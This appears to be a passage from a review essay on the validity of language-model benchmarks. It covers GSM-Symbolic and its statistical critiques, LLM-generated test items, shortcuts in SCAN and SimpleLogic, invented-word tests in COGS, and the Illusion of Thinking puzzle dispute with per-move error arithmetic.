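They generated 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in total, and tested 25 models, ranging from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

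Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the number of clauses. In one problem, the solver must find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31, or $36 without the second rate. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes brings the price to $24. Adding another that takes 25% off any bill over $10 brings it to $18.

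In the last variation, called NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the kiwi problem, they added that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted these five and answered 185.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One clause fewer | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
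|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 84.4% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers generally lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models probably matched patterns from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

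The table gives mixed support for this. Extra clauses hurt the small models badly but made no difference to o1-preview. A longer problem also gives any solver more chances to make a mistake, so a decline with length isn't by itself a sign of pattern matching. Some of the published scores look like copying errors. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version both have a score of 74.6% on questions with new names and numbers, although they scored 61% and 74% on the original questions.

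### The statistical objections

Most of the argument has been about the drop in scores between the original questions and the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 new scores with its original score, which they treated as exact. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected in 2025 that the original score is an estimate from only 100 questions. Phi-3-mini got 85 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 78% and 92%. Its score of 80.7% on the new versions falls within that range.

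In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so scores should hardly vary. This is a fair reply about variation, because a model that solves a problem about Oliver and fails the same problem about Sofia has a fault, whatever its average score. But their argument doesn't support the claim that scores fell, which was the main evidence for contamination.

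Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their statistical method accounts for some templates being harder than others and for the 50 versions of a question not being independent. They found a significant change for only eight models, before any correction for testing 20.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and dismissed it because models like Gemma 2 9B almost never got sums of that size wrong. But when Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This is a failure of control, because the templates were supposed to change the numbers while keeping the difficulty constant, and they made the arithmetic slightly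 harder.

The remaining effects seem to have different causes in different models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests it was bad at calculation. The smallest Gemma model stopped showing the effect when the worked examples listed the known quantities first. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns.

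A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, though. With 100 templates, the test could easily miss a true drop of two or three points. Of the original 25 models, 21 did worse on the new versions, which also suggests a real drop. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have done better on them.

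The objections don't affect the NoOp result. Adding a supposedly irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by 19 points and Phi-3-mini's by 67, far more than chance or slightly larger numbers could explain. But the clauses may not always be irrelevant. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins if the buyer plans to donate a few of each. A careful reader might well assume that the donation matters, since the question makes it a condition. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores to show how often people make the same mistake.

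### How newer models do

Changing the names and numbers in a problem now lowers accuracy only slightly. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model configurations and found that accuracy was on average 2.36 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The drop was 0.86 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and, at medium reasoning effort, 1.28 for GPT-5 and 5.20 for GPT-5.1. These gaps are too small to support a sweeping claim about reasoning, and the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's problems could account for some of them.

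It is harder to say how newer models handle irrelevant clauses, because the Apple researchers never released their NoOp questions. Qu and Gomes (2026) had to recreate them for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one. Qu and Gomes also wrote a control version of each question, adding a neutral description with the same length and numbers as the NoOp clause.

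Llama 3.3 70B answered hundreds of the control questions correctly but got the matching NoOp questions wrong, so extra length and extra numbers can't explain those errors. The matched pairs also let Qu and Gomes look for the cause inside the model. They copied its internal state from the control question into the NoOp question at different points in the calculation. Copying it early restored the right answer, but by layer 36 of 80 it had almost no effect. Their other experiments indicate that the model chooses which operations to perform between layers 22 and 36. The NoOp clause therefore seems to disrupt that choice, rather than the model's reading of the story or its arithmetic. This experiment required matched pairs, which the unaltered GSM8K questions don't provide.

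Two studies using Bangla problems suggest that the weakness lasted beyond the 2024 models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that up to four irrelevant details led both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to wrong conclusions. In *DAGGER* (2026), models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points when problems contained distractors, while one small standard model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Some of these errors may be due to the language, since models are trained on much less Bangla than English. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

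Templates keep a human author's story and sentence structure, and the answers are correct by construction. However, the 5,000 questions in GSM-Symbolic are based on only 100 stories. They can show whether a model solves a familiar kind of problem with new numbers, but they provide very little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar wording.

### Letting a language model write the items

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines whether language models, which can produce any number of new stories, can also produce good tests. It uses them to recreate parts of two benchmarks written by crowd workers, both of which ask questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies.

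CondaQA also includes edited passages. In one original passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. An edited version says that only the car survived. The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire, and the answer changes with the edit. Each question is asked about the original passage and three edited versions, and a model that understands the negation should answer all four correctly.

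Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, to write the questions. The instructions for crowd workers produced poor results, so the researchers wrote new prompts that split the task into small steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and further prompts filtered out unsuitable ones. In the final samples, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, meaning only that they followed the instructions for writers. This is a much narrower standard than construct validity.

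The researchers then showed 16 language researchers and doctoral students pairs of human-written and generated items and asked which item in each pair followed the instructions better. The participants mostly preferred the generated items. Among CondaQA questions that both the participant and the researcher considered valid, participants chose the generated question 53.3% of the time and the human-written one 20.0% of the time. The rest were ties.

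When Gill and colleagues gave both versions to five models, using only valid generated items, the generated questions were mostly easier. Without this result, a benchmark maker might reasonably have replaced the crowd workers based on the earlier evidence. The DROP scores measure how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | All four passages, human | All four passages, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
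|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% | 39.5% | 45.5% | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% | 37.2% | 47.7% | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% | 41.9% | 52.3% | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% | 51.2% | 36.4% | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 38.6% | 57.9 | 75.8 |

This is misleading because the generated items show no sign of it. They meet the specification and experts like them, so someone who saw only the generated DROP questions would conclude that GPT-4o reasons about quantities much better than the human-written questions suggest. The ranking of models can also change. On CondaQA, GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the human-written version and the highest on the generated one. On DROP, however, the ranking stayed the same.

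Gill and colleagues think the generated items are easier because they follow the instructions so closely. Crowd workers interpreted the instructions in their own ways, added touches that nobody had asked for, and wrote considerably longer questions for CondaQA. The step-by-step prompts that made the generated items valid may also have made them simpler. An advantage for GPT-4 Turbo on its own questions can't be the main reason, because other companies' models gained about as much on DROP.

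The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. The scores for all four passages imply only about 44 sets in each version, so a difference of six points is about three sets. The human questions also didn't go through the same screening as the generated ones, which Gill and colleagues kept only if one of them judged the question valid and at least two of three annotators gave the same answer. Participants in the preference study had judged only 58.1% of the human CondaQA questions valid, so some of the human version's extra difficulty may come from unclear questions and not be worth preserving.

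The difficulty of generated items depends heavily on which ones the researchers keep, so they aren't always easier. Singh and colleagues had language models rewrite the stories in GSM8K while keeping the numbers and the answer. For example, a problem about the spread of a plague became one about a rumour. The models they tested scored 4 points lower on average on the rewritten problems than on GSM8K. When the researchers rewrote GSM-Symbolic questions in the same way, the drop was 8.3 points.

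But Singh and colleagues had first tried the rewritten problems on three other models. If all three got a problem right, the researchers kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. This filter removes many easy problems, so it would lower scores even if the rewriting had no effect. A stricter setting produced larger drops.

When a language model writes the problems, the answers are also no longer guaranteed to be correct. Gill and colleagues had to collect 1,242 answers from people, at a cost of $1,744. Singh and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original answer, and at least two people checked every problem, but mistakes can still get through. In one of their examples, a shopper has $1,100, buys four crackers for $1 in total, gets $11 in change, and spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each, so she buys 1,088 pretzels. In a rewritten version that they describe as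 often harder, the shopper "spent $1100" and has 1% of her money left. Read literally, this means that she bought 1,099 of the dollar items, but a model that gave this answer would be marked wrong because the expected answer is still 1,088.

### Can experts tell the difference?

A benchmark can combine fluent wording with known answers by having a program generate the facts and a language model put them into words. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao et al., 2026) uses this method to test AI agents that analyse company data, with 58 questions about three fictional businesses. For a clothing brand, the program sets which product a customer bought, which sport the customer plays, what rating they gave and when. A language model then writes a review that reflects these facts without stating them all directly. The program keeps the facts in a table, but the agent has to infer them from thousands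 of words of text.

The researchers also test whether the generated text looks real. They pair a sample of generated items with human-written ones, put each pair in random order, and ask an expert in the field to pick the generated item. They revise the generator and repeat the test until the expert's success rate is close to chance, which is 50%.

This is an improvement on asserting that data are realistic, and other benchmark makers could easily copy it. But the result means little without the number of pairs, and the description of the procedure gives neither this number nor the final success rate. An expert who can spot the generated review 70% of the time will still get 12 or fewer of 20 pairs right about 23% of the time. Repeating the test until the result is near chance makes it more likely that the data will pass by luck.

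A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the expert judges one item at a time. Each review might be believable even if the collection is unlike any company's. In AvalancheBench's customer support task, 16% of the references to help documents point to the wrong document. An agent that trusts these references will do worse than it would at a company where only 2% are wrong, and no single support ticket would reveal the difference. Experts check that the questions and the kinds of data are plausible, but Kłeczek and colleagues don't ask them to check these proportions, reasoning that a good system should cope with any. That is a sensible demand, but it doesn't help a company predict how well the system will do on the company's data. Brunswik's rule that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people applies here.

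A task can also be unrealistic even when its text is realistic. Kłeczek and colleagues deliberately use small, well-documented databases so that they can trace errors to their source, although they recognise that large, unfamiliar databases are a serious difficulty in real companies. They could attribute only 2.5% of the lost points to wrong output from the AI tools that read text and images, and 36.3% to agents that misused or avoided those tools. However, the benchmark can't show how often an agent would fail to find the right table in a large, unfamiliar database.

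Passing for human work is therefore not enough to make generated data ecologically valid, and it may not always be necessary. In the CondaQA and DROP results, experts preferred the generated items, but the items were still easier for models. On the other hand, an expert might recognise generated reviews by their punctuation, which probably doesn't affect whether an agent can identify the product. Ecological validity depends on whether models behave the same way on generated and real data, and the only way to find out is to test them on both.

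## Is the fault in the model or in the test?

A researcher who writes a test in artificial language gives up realism for control, which is worthwhile only if the test isolates one ability. A model may pass without that ability by using a shortcut. It may also fail despite having the ability, because the question requires something else as well or has no right answer. CLUTRR's wrong labels caused undeserved failures. Undeserved passes are harder to notice, since people rarely investigate a good score.

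### Passing SCAN one word at a time

Bastings and colleagues noticed that phrase-by-phrase translation solves much of SCAN. For example, a network can translate "jump opposite left and walk thrice" by first translating "jump opposite left" and then outputting the action for "walk" three times. It never has to refer to the actions it has already produced. The only complication is "after", which occurs at most once in a command.

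"Jump to better conclusions: SCAN both left and right" tests this by cutting the connection that tells a network which action it produced last. It also reverses the SCAN dataset to make NACS, in which the model receives the actions and has to write a command that produces them. WALK JUMP can become either "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", and both count as correct. But the network must continue with "and" if it started with "walk", and with "after" if it started with "jump", so it has trouble choosing when it can't see its own last word.

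| Recurrent network | Random split, SCAN | Random split, NACS | "Turn left", SCAN | "Turn left", NACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Connection cut | 100% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |

The damaged network does as well as the intact one on SCAN's random split and much better on "turn left", so a high score on SCAN can't be evidence of a sophisticated ability. Translating phrase by phrase is a legitimate way to solve SCAN, but it is a mistake to assume that a network that does this could also handle a language where the method doesn't work.

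Bastings and colleagues recommend NACS as the more realistic test because a translator has to keep track of what it has already written. Their translation experiment only weakly supports this. Cutting the connection lowered the network's English–French BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 32.1 to 30.2. A network without the connection fails half of NACS but translates almost as well as one with it, so NACS may overstate the importance of this kind of memory as much as SCAN understates it.

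### Hints in the logic itself

A careful designer could in principle have foreseen SCAN's easy route, but *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes hints that no designer can entirely avoid. Its problems, called SimpleLogic, consist of facts about a person, some if-then rules and a question. For example, Alice is kind and happy. If she is kind and happy, she is proud, and if she is proud, she is calm. Is Alice calm? The answer is yes, and reaching it takes two steps. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and takes up to six steps. The generator chooses the adjectives at random, so knowing their meanings doesn't help.

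"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" first proves that BERT can solve the paper's deduction problems. With weights set by hand so that each layer after the first carries out one step of deduction, BERT solved every problem of up to ten steps. So if a trained BERT fails on these problems, the network's size can't be the reason.

They then generated problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements follow. In the answers-first method, they decided at random which statements are true, then picked facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on how it was generated. They trained one copy of BERT on problems from each method and tested both copies on problems from both methods.

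| Trained on | Tested on | Two-step problems | Six-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Each copy did almost perfectly on new problems from its own sample, but some scores on the other sample were barely better than chance. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that BERT had learned to reason. A copy trained on both samples still had the problem. It scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method.

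The number of rules partly explains this. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more likely to be yes when a problem has more rules. In the rules-first sample, the answer is yes for 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules. When the researchers rebalanced that sample so that the number of rules mostly stopped predicting the answer, BERT's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. On answers-first problems, a copy trained on the rebalanced sample scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the one trained on the original sample.

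Removing one hint therefore helps, but removing them all would require generating too many problems. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. Of 1,000 such problems, a balanced set can keep only the 92 with the answer no and 92 of the others, so the generator has to produce more than five problems for each one kept. Also balancing the average length of the rules raises the figure to 20 for some combinations, and adding the number of rules raises it to about 56. There are surely other hints that nobody has thought of.

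This is awkward for people who put control first, because SimpleLogic has what they ask for: known answers, no variation in wording and adjustable difficulty. But control also helped the researchers find the problem. They could draw a second sample of the same problems in which the hints worked differently, which nobody can do with a fixed collection of exam questions. The result mainly concerns models trained on a generator's output. A chatbot that sees one such problem in a prompt hasn't had hundreds of thousands of examples from which to learn that the answer is usually yes when there are many rules.

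### When the model already knows the word

SCAN's "jump" test and COGS's "hedgehog" sentences work only if the word appears in the model's training data nowhere except where the researcher put it. A pretrained model's training data almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as both subject and object. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing words. In Jean Berko's 1958 study of how children learn English, a child who saw one "wug" and then two had to supply the plural. The child could not answer from memory, as they might with "slugs", because nobody had heard "wugs" before.

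A 2022 study by COGS's designers and a colleague did something similar with T5, which had scored 83% on the COGS sentences that use words and structures in ways absent from the training data. It replaced the words withheld from certain contexts in training with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these didn't occur in T5's pretraining text, and then trained T5 on the modified COGS. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%. In another version, which gave each of these words a new entry in the model's vocabulary, accuracy ranged from 6% to 32%. In that version, a small T5 scored 75% without pretraining but only 28% with it.

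They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models recombine words. One of their controls makes this less certain for the invented strings.

They also tested the new words in familiar positions. If the training set contained "The bahufowu ate the cake", for example, the test might contain "The bahufowu ate the donut", which requires no recombination. T5 scored 70–78% on these sentences and 74–80% on sentences that put the word in a new position, compared with over 96% on both with real words. Recombination evidently didn't make the task harder, so the lower scores with new words probably reflect trouble with odd strings in general. With brand-new vocabulary entries, T5 scored up to 79% in familiar positions and 37% in new ones, which does look like a failure to recombine.

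*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the experiment to GeoQuery and to SCAN's "turn left" split. The accuracy of the pretrained models, T5 and BART, fell sharply when invented words replaced real ones, while models trained from scratch did about as well as before. This makes sense, because a network with no pretraining has had no more exposure to "river" than to "bahufowu". The swap also changed the models' ranking.

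The right replacement depends on the claim being tested. Invented strings are a fair test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar product names, which users often type. Adding entries to the vocabulary is much rarer, and poor results there may not matter to most users. They matter more to someone who wants to know whether the model follows rules that apply to any symbol.

Models that match pictures with captions have the same problem. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to control which combinations a model had seen in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the test moved from seen to unseen combinations. Rising scores on the usual benchmarks may therefore partly reflect memorization.

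### Unfair questions in COGS

COGS also produced undeserved failures. Its formulas label each thing with the position of its word in the sentence. In "Mila liked that the cake was offered to Emma", the cake is x4, counting from zero. Any other unused label would express the same meaning, but a model that used one would get no credit. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced COGS's most discouraging results to incidental details of the formulas. When they rewrote the formulas in equivalent forms and removed requirements unrelated to meaning, even basic models made some progress on tasks that had seemed impossible. The revised benchmark is still very hard, so the format explains only part of the failure.

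A question can also be unfair because the training data don't determine the answer. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compared an easy COGS task with one on which no current model makes any progress. They argue that the training data support the rule needed for the easy task, but leave the rule for the hard one ambiguous or even contradict it. A model that learned faithfully from those data could still get the hard task wrong.

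They also argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without defeating the purpose of the test. Pretraining exposes the model to words that the researcher meant to withhold, but it also supplies knowledge of English that a human learner would bring to the task.

SCAN's "jump" test has a similar weakness. Lake and Baroni conceded that one isolated command gives little evidence that "jump" is a verb. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that simple changes to the training data let standard networks solve this kind of test almost perfectly. The networks did fail to learn how to use "jump" from the original training set, but their design didn't make that failure inevitable.

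### The Illusion of Thinking

The most public dispute about undeserved failure began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple, including several who had worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested reasoning models on puzzles. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because school and competition problems may have leaked into training data and offer no way to adjust the difficulty. Each of their four puzzles has a single setting, *N*:

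- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves *N* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
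- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges *N* stacked blocks into a given pattern.

The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had up to 64,000 tokens per answer and 25 attempts at each size.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Claude almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. As puzzles neared the size at which a model failed completely, its reasoning got shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities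 that generalize.

### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. One of its objections is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original experiment included such puzzles and counted every response as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version, explaining that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle. They also pointed out that the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

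The objection about output limits is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, so the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would need roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the limit, but the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests instead that models cut their answers short to save space. One model did write "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But this can't be the usual explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, and cutting an answer short doesn't make the moves in it illegal.

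Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. This shows that the models can state the method, but it's not strong evidence that they could work it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues also make this point, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Still, someone who writes the correct program but makes a mistake in carrying out thousands of moves by hand has a different problem from someone who doesn't understand the puzzle, and the original scoring doesn't distinguish between them.

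### The arithmetic of long solutions

To move *N* disks, the solver moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^*N* − 1 moves in total. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$P = p^{\,2^N - 1}$$

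The table shows the results for three levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in about 36% of attempts and a 15-disk puzzle in about six of every quadrillion. A graph of its accuracy would show a collapse, even though the model uses the same method and has the same error rate per move at both sizes.

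DeepSeek-R1's results look a lot like this. It solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and failed at nine. An accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that success rate at eight disks and one of about 3% at nine. At that rate, a set of 25 attempts would contain no successes more than 40% of the time.

The same reasoning weakens two of the replies to the critics. Shojaee and colleagues stress that the first error comes early in the solution. This is evidence against output limits as the cause, but a constant error rate also predicts it. At 99% accuracy per move, half of all attempts go wrong within the first 69 moves, however long the puzzle is. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This removes chance from the choice of token, but the most likely token can still be wrong. On Blocks World, the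 collapse came at 4 blocks with temperature zero and at 30 with normal sampling, so the threshold isn't a fixed limit on the model's reasoning.

Independent errors are only a rough assumption. Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which suggests that its error rate depends on the size of the puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent formula fits long, repetitive tasks poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, which determines what earlier text the model uses at each step, build up together until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When that number is two, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

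$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

By this formula, a model that succeeds half the time at some length succeeds 94% of the time at half that length and 16% of the time at double. With independent errors, the figures would be 71% and 25%. Accumulating noise can therefore make accuracy fall even more steeply with length than independent errors would. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to three models. It usually fitted well, though it failed completely in one case.

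A collapse on Tower of Hanoi is thus poor evidence that a model can't reason. It does show that the model can't reliably carry out a few hundred steps without help, which is a real limitation. This limitation also explains why supplying the method didn't help, since a model that already knows the method needs to carry it out more accurately.

Occasional errors don't easily explain the failures on shorter puzzles. The models collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. To succeed only 5% of the time, a model with independent errors would have to get about one move in eight wrong. For the same success rate on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, it would have to get nearly one in four wrong. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing is less common on the web than Tower of Hanoi, so the models may have seen fewer examples of it in training.

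### What survived the re-runs

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. They did not reproduce most of the River Crossing result. Gemini easily solved the small puzzles with a boat for two and also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

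The number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but little planning. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are very few valid solutions. Gemini's success with 100 pairs shows that it can repeat a simple pattern many times, but its trouble with five pairs is better evidence about planning.

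The Tower of Hanoi result held up when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from where the previous answer had ended. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. This rules out the length of a single answer as the cause, but not accumulated errors, because the model still had to make as many correct moves in total. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

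Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time in a simulator. The simulator blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each step, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks themselves. The models' accuracy collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they tended to get stuck in loops.

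This is the best evidence that more than small slips is involved. Every legal position in Tower of Hanoi can lead to the solution, so a model that made an occasional mistake could recover. These models returned to earlier positions and often repeated what they had done there. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once and seem to have used the standard versions of both models in the simulator, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

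### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, adding Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and others to the original kinds. The models again did well on small puzzles, and accuracy often dropped by more than 50% past a certain size. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The six models differ widely in strength and include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so general statements about the group are a poor guide to its newest members. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026.

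Their interpretation also conflicts with the formula they give for independent errors, which they note leads to a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi. They expect a model that really reasons to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and they treat an abrupt drop as a sign that it relies on familiar patterns. A model that applied the right method with a small, constant error rate would therefore fail their test of genuine reasoning. They define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point.

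*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 101 models on generated problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group, which includes Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic puzzles. Overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano when they had no access to tools. These drops give some idea of how much a model loses when it has to carry out every step itself.

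### Checks that separate the two kinds of error

Test designers can run several checks against undeserved failures before testing any model. The generator behind *BeyondBench* uses solvers, programs that search systematically for solutions, to confirm that each problem has an answer. It accepts every valid answer when there are several, and it leaves out problems whose solutions wouldn't fit within a model's output limit. Checking that an answer exists would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles. The length check is less reliable for reasoning models, because the estimate for Tower of Hanoi counts only the written moves, not the reasoning before them.

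The researcher can then ask for the same answer in another form, as with the rewritten COGS formulas or the request for a program. If accuracy jumps, the original format was part of the difficulty. However, the new form has to require the same ability, and a model may be able to write a memorized program without it.

A researcher who suspects that a pass is undeserved can run a baseline like those in CLEVR, such as a simple model given only the number of rules. Drawing a second sample from the same set of problems by a different method tests for hints that nobody has thought of. When a test depends on a new word, the researcher should replace it with an invented one and also test the invented word in familiar positions. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the model failed to recombine words or just had trouble with a strange string.

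These checks can show that a pass was undeserved, but they can't prove that one was deserved, because the test may contain another hint that nobody has found. A claim of failure is easier to support, because a researcher can check that the question has a correct answer, a fair format and enough information.

For long tasks, accuracy per step is more informative than the share of perfect solutions. *LEAD* (2026) describes a suitable comparison for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in which the prompt gives the model the best strategy. In one condition, the model works through many moves in a single response. In the other, it sees only the current position and makes one move. If it makes isolated moves almost perfectly but fails over a long run, it can apply the strategy but has trouble keeping track of where it is in the puzzle. If it often gets isolated moves wrong, the length of the puzzle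 doesn't explain those errors.

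## Do synthetic and human-written benchmarks rank models alike?

A synthetic benchmark can help someone choose between models even if its scores are far too high or too low, as long as it ranks the models in roughly the right order. Nobody knows the right order for certain, so researchers check whether synthetic benchmarks rank models similarly to human-written ones.

### How to measure agreement

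*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term concurrence for the correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the same modelling approaches. A modelling approach is a network design and a training procedure. The study trained each approach afresh on every benchmark and tested it on other items from the same benchmark. Concurrence therefore shows whether a modelling approach that does well on one benchmark also tends to do well on another when retrained for it, but not whether a single trained model can do well on both.

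The main measure is Kendall's tau (τ), which depends only on the order of the scores. For every pair of models, the researcher checks whether both benchmarks favour the same one. If *C* is the number of pairs on which they agree, *D* the number on which they disagree, and *n* the number of models, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

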